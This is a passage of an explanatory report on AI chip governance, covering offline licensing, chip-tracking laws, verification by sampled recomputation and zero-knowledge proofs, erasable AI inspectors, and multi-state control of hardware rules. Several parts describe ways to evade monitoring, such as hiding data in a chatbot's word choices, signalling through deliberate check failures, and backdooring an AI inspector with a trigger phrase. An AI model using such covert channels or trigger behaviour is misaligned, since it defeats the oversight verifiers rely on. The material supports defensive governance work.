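A tracker can reveal that 1,500 chips have disappeared, but it can't stop anyone from using them. Offline licensing, which RAND's Kulp and colleagues also examined in 2024, could prevent that use and is the closest to a kill switch among the designs in serious discussion.

A licensed chip contains a meter and the public half of a key belonging to the licensing body. The body uses the secret half to sign a licence for that chip, which lets it run for a set time or perform a set number of operations. The chip checks the signature and starts its meter. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner could load the licence from a memory stick.

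Before renewing a licence, the licensing body could ask for a location check, an inspection or a record of the chip's work. Suppose the regulator of the hypothetical data centre issued 90-day licences. In that time the 20,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit of 10²⁶. The owner would therefore have to renew the licences before a training run could reach the limit, and smuggled chips would stop working within three months.

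A conventional kill switch needs someone to send a command, so an owner can escape it by disconnecting the chip from the network. Under offline licensing, the chip stops unless someone renews its licence. This is harder to evade but also more dangerous for honest owners. A government could disable a foreign data centre by not renewing its licences, and a bankruptcy or cyberattack at the licensing body could have the same effect without the government intending it.

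Good design could reduce the danger of accidents. If all 20,000 licences expired on the same day, a week-long failure that began the day before would stop every chip. If the expiry dates were spread evenly over 90 days and owners renewed at the last minute, the same failure would stop only about 1,560. If owners could renew a month early, it wouldn't have to stop any. But these precautions wouldn't protect an owner from a government that deliberately refused to renew.

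The meter also has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Nvidia's limit on mining with its graphics cards failed even though the company controlled both the hardware and the drivers. An AI chip is worth far more than a graphics card, so a smuggler could afford to spend much more on removing the restriction.

Kulp and colleagues presented these mechanisms partly as a bargain in which chips that included them might become exempt from some export controls. Buyers in countries that can't otherwise get the best chips might accept a licence that expires, but those who can already get them without restrictions would have little reason to agree.

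The table compares what the different measures would do.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 | Fleet Intelligence | Offline licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports location | Yes | Location check is one option | Yes | Only if renewal requires it |
| Reports workload | To be studied | No longer named in the study | Partly, through power use and activity | Only the amount used, if renewal requires it |
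| Limits performance | To be studied | Not directed | No, according to Nvidia | Possible when a licence expires |
| Shuts down the chip | To be studied | Not directed | No, according to Nvidia | Yes, if nobody renews the licence |

### Would it make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required mechanisms could give attackers new openings. It also says the study in the original bills could lead to performance limits or a kill switch.

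In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had done serious damage by hiding malicious code in an update to Orion, a network monitoring product from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. An attacker who slipped code into an update of the Fleet Intelligence agent could similarly reach servers at many cloud companies at once. The genuine agent's read-only design would offer little protection, because the attacker's version wouldn't have to be read-only. Customers with enough staff could reduce this risk by checking the public code before installing each update.

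Supporters can reply that a location check needs very little code. The chip only has to sign a number and return it, which newer chips can already do. The June amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The department would also have to consider whether further mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

This is a good reply for a simple check, but less so for the tool Nvidia has chosen. Fleet Intelligence collects temperatures, power use and much else that a regulator looking for smuggled chips doesn't need. A legal requirement limited to location could therefore expose less information than Nvidia's own programme, provided the company couldn't meet it by requiring everyone to use Fleet Intelligence.

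The government's records would need protection even if the chips were secure. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a list of every exported chip, with its location and user, would learn who was building large AI projects and where. The department could record only the country of most chips and leave exact addresses with the exporters, although an inspector would then have to ask the exporter for an address before visiting.

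### Would foreign buyers go elsewhere?

Critics also fear that foreign customers won't trust American chips that report to an American company or government. China's complaint about the H20 suggests that this distrust can arise before any tracking requirement exists. The Chinese regulator objected to proposals by American politicians, and Nvidia's denial could not prove that the chip had no hidden functions.

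The episode also weakens the claim that the United States can keep China's trust by rejecting location checks. China summoned Nvidia when no tracking law existed and Nvidia had not yet announced its fleet software. China also wants its own companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had other reasons to discourage them from buying the H20. In July 2026, when Congress moved to put the Act and two other export bills into the defence bill, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). But bans on selling chips and equipment probably matter more to China than a location check.

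Other countries may be easier to reassure, and supporters argue that location checks could help these countries buy more chips. In his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*, Senator Tom Cotton says that better security would let the United States keep expanding access to its technology. The Senate bill also suggests that reliable checks could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. This might appeal to a Malaysian cloud company that would otherwise wait months for an export licence.

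However, both versions required the check but left the promised flexibility optional. The department would only have to report recommendations for relaxing the controls, so foreign customers could accept the monitoring and still not get chips more easily. The June amendment lets the Commerce Secretary waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, but the Secretary would first have to show Congress detailed evidence, including that existing export powers had not solved the problem. By then, customers might already have signed contracts with other suppliers.

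Nobody has a good estimate of how many sales chipmakers would lose because of location checks. Sales to China depend on American bans and Chinese industrial policy as well as on trust, and Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is too recent for its effect on their purchases to be visible.

### Would a tracker stay a tracker?

The evidence is mixed on whether location checks will grow into something more powerful. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool went from optional to compulsory for foreign neoclouds in less than a year. Reber had defended phone-finding software partly because users could choose it, and these customers no longer have that choice. But the Chip Security Act became narrower over roughly the same period. The original version listed changes to a chip's functions as something to study, while the House versions dropped this and added the clause on kill switches.

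So public debate in Congress seems to have restrained the law more than competition restrained Nvidia. One reason may be that chip makers could lobby against the parts of the Act they disliked, while a small cloud company has little leverage over a supplier whose chips it needs.

Rules about renting chips are likely to create pressure for more monitoring. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying those chips. TechPowerUp reports that Fleet Intelligence will help apply these rules. But a location check can't show who is renting a chip, so enforcing the rules requires rental records. If tenants hide behind front companies, the next step might be to examine their workloads.

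Foster plans to go further, and told *MIT Technology Review* that he intended to introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips. Depending on the bill's details, the licences could be enforced only through legal penalties or by the chips themselves. Enforcement by the chips would give the government the power Nvidia warned about in 2025.

Congress could make that step harder by forbidding the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, instead of saying only that the Act doesn't direct the department to require one. This would give foreign buyers a firmer promise, since the department couldn't impose a kill switch without a new law. The drawback is that smuggled chips would keep working after the tracker had reported them missing.

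## Can a developer prove compliance without revealing its secrets?

A location check doesn't show what a chip is doing. Records of the chip's activity would, but they contain the secrets a developer most wants to keep. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades.

### A green light for a warhead

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead and not scrap metal. Plutonium gives off gamma rays, so a detector could identify it from outside. But the full measurement could also help someone work out how the warhead was built.

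An information barrier is a computer that sits between the detector and the inspectors. Under a scheme that the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on from 1996 to 2002, the computer would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was the kind used in weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. It would then show a green or red light, and the inspectors would never see the measurement. The project produced demonstration equipment, but nobody used it for real inspections.

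Both sides have to trust this computer. If the inspectors built it, the owner might fear that it secretly stored the measurement. If the owner built it, the inspectors might fear a hidden switch that turned the light green for anything. Examining it together helps only if they can understand everything inside, which is hard with a modern chip because it has billions of transistors.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya reports that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers at Princeton, for example, built an information barrier based on a 1970s home computer processor because it has only a few thousand transistors.

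Verifying AI is harder than verifying warheads because the questions are more complicated. The warhead computer makes the same few measurements every time, whereas an AI verifier might want to know which model a company ran, how much computing it used for training, or whether anyone used the model to design a weapon. A processor from the 1970s also can't rerun a large language model. But a company can copy and fingerprint data exactly, which nobody can do with plutonium, and this makes other designs possible.

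### Fingerprint everything, recheck a little

In one design, the company commits to a complete record of its data centre's traffic, and random pieces of the work are then rerun to check the record. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need a data centre that both sides trusted, which they called "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid needing any chip that both sides must trust.

Suppose a user sends a message to a chatbot. A network tap, like the device on the cable in the hypothetical data centre, fingerprints the traffic in batches as the message goes in and the reply comes out. It doesn't interpret the contents, so it can't distinguish a chat from a software update. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. The company has to keep the original data, or be able to reproduce it exactly, along with an index showing which fingerprints belong to which job.

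The verifier relies on the tap, so the company may suspect that the tap is being used to spy on it. The cable that carries the fingerprints therefore passes through an optical splitter, which gives the company a copy of everything the tap sends. The company can then recompute the fingerprints to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The splitter is little more than fused glass fibres and has no electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing of its light pulses, so a device belonging to the company resends the signal with different timing. The verifier gets a copy of this new signal too, to check that the company hasn't changed the fingerprints.

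Days or months later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the data centre. The company supplies the original data, the model and the settings it used. The room holds at least three groups of computers, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each group checks the data against the fingerprints, reruns the model on the same input and compares the result with the company's record. It then checks whether the job followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.

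Nothing leaves the room unless the groups agree. If they find no problem, the output could be just the list of fingerprints they checked.

The fast AI chips in the sealed room are too complicated for either side to trust fully, so Cankaya would put a much simpler device in charge of each group of chips. This device gives the chips the input but not the output that the company claims to have produced, so a compromised chip can't pass the test by copying that output.

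If the company can't produce data that matches a fingerprint, it has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different output is harder to interpret. AI chips can give slightly different results for the same request, depending on which other requests they process at the same time, so the company also has to record which requests were processed together. Even then, a mismatch could come from a lie, a software bug or a faulty chip. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation, but that cheating would become safer if everyone expected bugs. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

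### How many samples are enough?

If a fraction *f* of the work is undeclared and the verifier checks *k* random samples, its chance of finding any of the undeclared work is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 1% undeclared and 300 samples, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total amount of work makes almost no difference, so 300 samples work about as well for a billion jobs as for a million. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that 3,200 samples would give a 96% chance of finding cheating in 0.1% of records.

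The number of random samples a verifier needs depends on the rule. In the hypothetical data centre, 1% of the chip time equals 200 chips, which would take about 40 years to exceed the limit of 10²⁶ operations. An owner who wanted to exceed it within a year would need about 40% of the chip time, and six random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of that time.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. If one chat in a million helps someone make a nerve agent, 300 samples have a 0.03% chance of including such a chat. The verifier would need about three million samples for a 95% chance. This design therefore suits rules about large projects better than rules about individual conversations.

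The formula also assumes that the verifier samples from everything the chips did. If the owner supplied the list of work to sample from, it could leave out the forbidden work, and no number of samples would find it. The taps help because the owner has to explain all the traffic that crosses them. But the taps don't record a computation that sends nothing out of the building. In that case, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* aims only to stop the owner from getting the results out.

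The verifier would need other evidence to detect the computation itself. Baker and colleagues suggest sensors that measure the chips' power use, which the verifier can compare with the declared work.

### What can still get out of the building

The verifier doesn't see the company's data, but the flow of fingerprints would show it roughly how busy the data centre was, unless the tap sent them at a constant rate. The verifier's computers in the sealed room could also be programmed to send it signals by failing.

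Suppose the room runs 1,000 checks a year. If the verifier's computers could spoil any of them, the pattern of failures could carry up to 1,000 bits. If the agreement allowed at most ten failures, it could carry only about 78 bits, or roughly ten characters of text. Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter, because the computers in the room handle model weights and customers' data. A single bit could reveal whether a rival's next model uses a particular technique.

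The owner might also smuggle out the results of secret work by hiding them in the chatbot's ordinary replies. A model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the owner could encode data in the choice of word. Rerunning the model exposes most such tampering, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through, because the rerun must allow for small differences between chips. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could send out a terabyte this way in under three days, enough for the weights of a large model trained in secret. Making the model's outputs exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

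Another risk is that the company has to store its customers' traffic, or the means to reproduce it, for as long as the verifier might ask about it. This conflicts with deleting private data quickly, and a court could demand the stored traffic, as happened with ChatGPT's logs.

Many of the parts already exist. Cankaya notes that Frankfurt's stock exchange uses taps to record its network traffic. But nobody has tested the fingerprinting device on a real data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Its simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Purpose-built equipment would be far faster than the simulation, however. Baker and colleagues think people will probably be able to get around such systems until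 researchers do substantially more work on them.

Each side can rely on its own computers, but both have to trust the physical security of the building. Guards, cameras or sensors must ensure that nobody runs a cable around the tap. This makes the design more intrusive than remote attestation, but also means one stolen key can't defeat it.

### Proving a reply without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room. The company would run the model itself and send the verifier a proof that it had done the calculation correctly. The verifier could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

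A simpler example shows how a verifier can check a long calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion small multiplications. To check a claimed answer, a verifier can pick a random list of 1,000 numbers and multiply the answer by it. It then multiplies the second table by the same list, multiplies the first table by the result, and checks whether the two final lists match. This takes only three million small multiplications. A wrong answer will almost certainly fail if whoever produced it didn't know the random list in advance.

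Modern proof systems also use random checks that can expose an error anywhere in a calculation. The company first commits to the weights and the intermediate results. The checks depend on those commitments, so the company can't adjust its results to pass. In a zero-knowledge system, the company also mixes in random numbers so its answers to the checks reveal nothing about the weights.

The main obstacle has been the amount of computation such proofs require. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described them as infeasible for large models. That November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of them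 for each token, so the proof requires much less computation.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve can process about 110 tokens a second on one high-end H100 chip. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes and takes around 17 seconds to check. The company also has to spend 39 minutes committing to the model, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), only one other system had produced proofs for this model before, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, compared with an average of about nine seconds for FlashProve.

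Proving a reply still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally, so a company couldn't afford to prove every reply, but it could prove a random sample. At FlashProve's speed, 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 47 minutes, which would cost less than $3 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. Cankaya treats such proofs as a backup plan that could replace the sealed room once they are good enough.

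*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, explains that by default FlashProve checks only one token, the model's top prediction for what follows a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check whether the company picked words at random in the way it promised, and the proof still passes if the company cuts a reply short. The text is limited to 1,024 tokens, much too short for many AI agents.

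FlashProve also replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. On two sets of test text, this changed the most likely next token 6.8% and 9.4% of the time. The proof covers the whole-number version, so a company that wants exact proofs has to serve that version to its customers.

Even a perfect proof of a reply shows only that the reply came from the model with a particular fingerprint, not that the model is safe. An evaluator that had tested a model with the same fingerprint could still use the proof to check whether the company was really using that model. Constantin reports that regulators could similarly check whether a provider's chips were serving approved models. But proofs for some replies don't rule out that the company is running another model on other chips.

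Whoever checks a reply normally knows the prompt and the answer. Users can check their own chats without losing any privacy, but a regulator checking other people's chats would need a proof that hides the text too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a method meant to hide a company's secret instructions and the model's hidden reasoning, and to work with random word choice and ordinary arithmetic. So far Song has demonstrated it only on much smaller models, and part of the argument that it keeps secrets is unfinished.

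### When the proof itself leaks

Some proofs reveal secrets. Solberg's Sable covers a whole reply, including random word choices and the decision to stop, and it handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. This doesn't matter for a model that anyone can download, but a company with secret weights couldn't use Sable safely, because a busy chatbot would reach 20,000 replies very quickly.

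A verifier using FlashProve has to trust the mathematics and the software, but not a chip maker, a guard or the company. Anthropic and its academic partners used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol keeps secrets and rejects false claims. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the code people run all match. The program that creates FlashProve's proofs has had no such formal check, and a mistake in it could leak the company's weights. A mistake in the program that checks those proofs could let a company get a false claim accepted.

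Safety tests could use the same approach. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses a test, and the developer proves the result. The developer can't swap in a safer model after seeing the questions, but it could train its next model on them, so the auditor would need new questions each time.

Proving how a company trained a model would take much more computation. If the overhead matched FlashProve's lower figure, proving a 145-day training run would occupy the same chips for almost 29 years. The verifier would have to check a random sample of training steps instead.

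A verifier that can accept some disclosure can use faster methods. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to a record of the model's intermediate results and then opens randomly chosen parts. This cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. But opening part of a record normally means showing it to the verifier, so the method may work best when the verifier already has the weights or does its checking in a sealed room.

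### An inspector that can be erased

Rerunning a job or proving how a reply was produced can show which model a company used, but not whether a safety report is misleading or a redaction was necessary. Human evaluators can judge those questions but can't forget what they have read, whereas an AI system could read the same material and then be erased.

The company and the verifier would first agree on an AI model, its instructions and a short list of possible verdicts, such as "supported", "not supported" or "unclear". They would load the model onto computers in a sealed room, and each side would check the model's fingerprint. The company would then supply its documents, code or transcripts. The model could read as much as it needed, but only one of the agreed verdicts could leave the room. Afterwards, both sides would wipe the computers.

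Such an inspector could have compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged whether the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers a fair impression. A member of Parliament would have learned the verdict but nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

Deleting a file doesn't prove that it is gone, because a copy may remain elsewhere in the machine. Cankaya describes a stronger method, in which the verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the computer has kept something else in that space, it can't return all the right pieces in time. This would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a few hundred AI chips, and hours for their storage drives. For a small room, it might be simpler to destroy the drives. Early experiments with the method are under way.

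Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complicated claims without revealing secrets, but that this depended on favourable developments in AI. Models have since become much better at reading code and long documents, so getting both sides to trust such a system is now probably harder than making it capable enough.

Whoever trained the AI inspector might have taught it to approve any document containing a certain phrase. The company being inspected writes the documents that the inspector reads, and could include passages designed to mislead it. Using several inspectors from different developers would help, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Both sides could test an inspector by hiding known violations in sample documents and counting how many it finds. This would expose an unreliable inspector, but someone trying to cheat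 would use a method the testers hadn't thought of.

A verdict without reasons is also hard to challenge. If the inspector answers "not supported", an honest company and the public will both want to know why, but a fuller explanation may reveal more of the company's secrets.

### What fits in a kilobyte

Limiting the output of the sealed room protects some secrets much better than others. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte. If only a kilobyte a day can leave the room, leaking the whole model would take about 2.7 million years.

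But a kilobyte is about 150 words of English, which could be enough to describe a valuable training method, and leaking it would take one day. If the room released only one bit a day, leaking the same 150 words would take about 22 years.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if the verifier chooses the questions. With 20 of them, it can distinguish between about a million possibilities. For example, it could ask whether a training run used more than a certain number of chips, then keep halving the range until it had almost the exact figure. The developer and the verifier therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the size of the output, and rule out follow-up questions that would narrow down a secret.

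Output limits are also much harder to apply to a working chatbot than to a sealed room. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that AI companies' servers can produce roughly a terabyte of text a day, as much data as a trillion-parameter model. A company can't cap this text at a kilobyte without shutting down the service, so it has to check that the text is what the model should have produced.

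| | Sampled recomputation | Zero-knowledge proofs | AI inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can still reveal | Activity levels, the verdict, and a few bits through deliberate failures | The proven statement, and more if the software is faulty | The verdict and any explanation |
| What people have to trust | Their own computers, the optical parts and the building's security | The mathematics and the software | The inspector's training, the sealed room and the wiping |
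| How mature it is | Many parts exist, but the full system is untested | Working prototypes for replies, less developed for training | Mostly a proposal |
| What it can't prove | That the chips did nothing that left no evidence | That the company ran no other models | That the inspector wasn't fooled |

### The data centre nobody declared

All three designs start with a data centre, a model or a set of documents that the verifier already knows about. None can prove that the company or country has no others. The nuclear version has the same limit, since a green light for one warhead doesn't rule out another in a different building.

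Baker and colleagues therefore treat searching for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. A hidden data centre could be quite small. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in a year would take about 7,900 of the chips used in the hypothetical data centre, or about 0.2% of the data-centre chips that TechInsights estimated Nvidia shipped in 2023. They would use perhaps 10 to 15 megawatts of electricity, which is not unusual for a large factory.

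Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than looking for secret buildings. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a cheat could split a training run across several ordinary-looking sites. But a chip register would have to be extremely accurate to show that 0.2% of chips were missing, and it can't easily account for chips a country acquired before the register began.

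People may notice what is missing from the register. Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues propose rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A secret project of this size needs engineers to run it, and any of them might talk. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are also much closer to ready than the technical systems. Unlike with random samples, though, nobody can calculate their chance of success, which depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

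## Who should control verification tools, and should they be built at all?

Technical limits protect secrets only until someone changes them, so it matters who can approve a change. A sealed room that releases one bit a day could release a gigabyte a day after a software update, and a chip that only reports its location could start to require a licence.

### A supervisor in a sealed box

The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) deals with this question in unusual detail. David Dalrymple developed the original idea, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned a three-part report on it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a second processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and can read everything that goes in or out. This guarantee processor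 could sign a statement that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without giving the exact number.

If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The tamper sensors work separately from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely.

The guarantee processor could be limited to verification, which means producing evidence for the owner to hand over, or it could also enforce rules by refusing to run certain work. If a training run in the hypothetical data centre passed the limit, a regulator relying on verification would learn of it and then have to act, whereas a processor that enforced the limit would stop the run itself.

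*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called FlexHEG devices "conceptual", and Petrie and colleagues thought good enough physical security and verification methods could take several years.

Dalrymple originally hoped for chips that would enforce the rules without telling any authority who owned them or where they were. The rules would also have limited all future rules, so that no update could make a chip start reporting to a government. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define a word like "backdoor" precisely enough for a computer to recognise every example, and then put the definition in software that nobody could ever correct. They also doubted that people with the power to set the rules would agree to limit that power. Protection against a bad update therefore depends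 mostly on who has to sign it.

### How the rules would change

The third part of the report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Aarne and Petrie (2025), proposes a procedure for chips that several states control together. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or groups of states, in each guarantee processor. The processor accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them.

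Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and a clock inside the device keeps track. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the chip locks. Without expiry, an owner who disliked a new rule could keep using the old version forever.

But if the approvers couldn't agree on the next version before the deadline, every chip under the agreement would stop. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of approvers extend the current version.

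Suppose each of five states has a 10% chance of refusing to sign a necessary update. If all five must sign, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. If three signatures are enough for an extension, the chance that the extension fails is below 1%. Requiring only three signatures for new rules would make abuse easier, though. If each state had a 10% chance of agreeing to an abusive rule, the rule would pass about once in 117 attempts with three signatures required and once in 100,000 with five. These figures assume that the states decide independently. Allies often don't, so unanimity would probably protect less well than these figures suggest.

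Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. All five states might agree on a stricter rule, and three of them might then secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of their data centres. The chips there couldn't detect that a newer version existed. Attestation would show which version a chip was running, but a state could claim that those chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices holding the approvers' keys could number every update and reject conflicting ones, though they leave the details to further research.

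Another option is to let a large majority of votes change the rules. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need four votes to block it alone. The others could outvote a state with fewer and slow down a type of chip that it used more than they did. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. The drawback of a veto is that the rules could never be stricter than the least worried approver would accept.

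Some designs would limit what even unanimous approvers could do. When its rules expired, a chip could fall back on a permanent baseline that allowed small computations, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. Such a baseline would be hard to build into early versions. A simpler option is a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter. Owners would be safe from new demands, but the approvers couldn't respond to a newly discovered danger, and owners could decline an update that fixed a security flaw.

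### Four possible controllers

With the same hardware, the approver could instead be the company that made it, a single government or the owner.

| Who can change the rules | Possible abuse | Possible deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker | Favouring some customers, or obeying its own government against others | The company fails or stops supporting old chips |
| One government | Refusing licences to critics or foreign rivals | Foreign buyers and governments reject the chips |
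| A group of states | Acting together against a member or an outsider | A veto blocks new rules, or too few states sign an extension |
| The chip's owner | Dropping a rule when it becomes inconvenient | The owner refuses to prove anything |

Letting the chip maker control verification tools is closest to the present arrangement, since Nvidia already holds the root keys for its chips. A company can fix a flaw quickly because it doesn't need anyone else's consent. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial designs would be secure enough for a treaty, because chip makers rush to release new products and buyers can't easily judge how secure those products are.

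A government that licensed each chip could stop smuggled ones, but it could also refuse a licence to the newspaper in the hypothetical data centre. Aarne and Petrie consider a region lock less open to abuse. The chip would work only if it was close enough to an authorised server, so whoever ran the servers could cut off a whole area but couldn't single out one tenant.

Shared control by a group of states is harder for any one member to misuse, but members could still use it for blackmail. With three approvers, any two could threaten to shut down the third's chips by refusing an extension. The two states' own chips would lock too, which should make the threat less credible unless they had secretly found a way around the lock.

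Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when one of two rival blocs would gain by breaking an agreement. In the model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth *U*, and losing it is worth nothing. An unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides with probability *d*. If it doesn't, the bloc that broke the agreement first wins with probability *w*. A bloc therefore gains by breaking the agreement first only if *U*(1 − *d*)*w* is greater than 1. If *U* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, it needs a better than 74% chance of winning. If *U* is 2 and *d* is still 10%, a 56% chance is enough.

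Chips that enforce rules could raise *w*, because a bloc that disabled the enforcement on its own chips would face a rival whose chips were still restricted. If the chips only verify compliance, the rival can respond as soon as it notices a violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, even though the chips wouldn't stop anyone from breaking it. This result depends heavily on *U*, which nobody knows how to measure.

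Leaving control with the owner fits this approach. Owners could make binding commitments. For example, they could lock their chips into a training limit for a year and prove to others that they had. Petrie and colleagues think chips that only verify, perhaps with such commitments but without forced updates, would come closest to the spirit of Dalrymple's idea. The owner would know what it was proving and could refuse. But a government could make refusal illegal, and an owner who didn't fear punishment could ignore the rules.

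Whoever manufactures the guarantee processor might also be able to control it through a hidden flaw, without needing anyone's signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the report, separates the processor from the enclosure partly so that different parties can make them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the device locking if the two outputs didn't match. A flaw in one processor would then not be enough to cheat, but either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give a different output.

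They also propose that inspectors test about one in 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

### When the customer fears the supplier

A government can reject a product because the supplier keeps control over how it is used. For example, Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused to relax the terms, the department excluded Claude from its supply chain in March 2026.

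In September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to the opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block national security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

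The law concerns people who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this didn't require a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court. CCIA objects that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to pressure contractors. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

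If the American military won't rely on an American company that states its restrictions openly, a foreign government has at least as much reason to distrust chips whose rules an American company can rewrite. Control by the chip maker is therefore a poor basis for a treaty.

The case may also be a warning about control by one government. In August a federal judge in California, ruling on a parallel designation under a different law, found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. But the appeals court concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request.

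### Limits on the verifier

Laws and institutions can limit what a verifier does with a tool, even if they can't change how it works.

Fixing a verification tool's purpose in law is meant to prevent function creep. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could commit to using FlexHEG only against genuine threats to international security, and protect that commitment in national law or even a constitution. That wording would have to be much narrower, because the Anthropic case shows how much can depend on one word, such as "manipulate". A rule about training runs above 10²⁶ operations is harder to stretch to other uses. The Chip Security Act states its purpose, preventing the diversion of chips, but doesn't forbid a kill switch.

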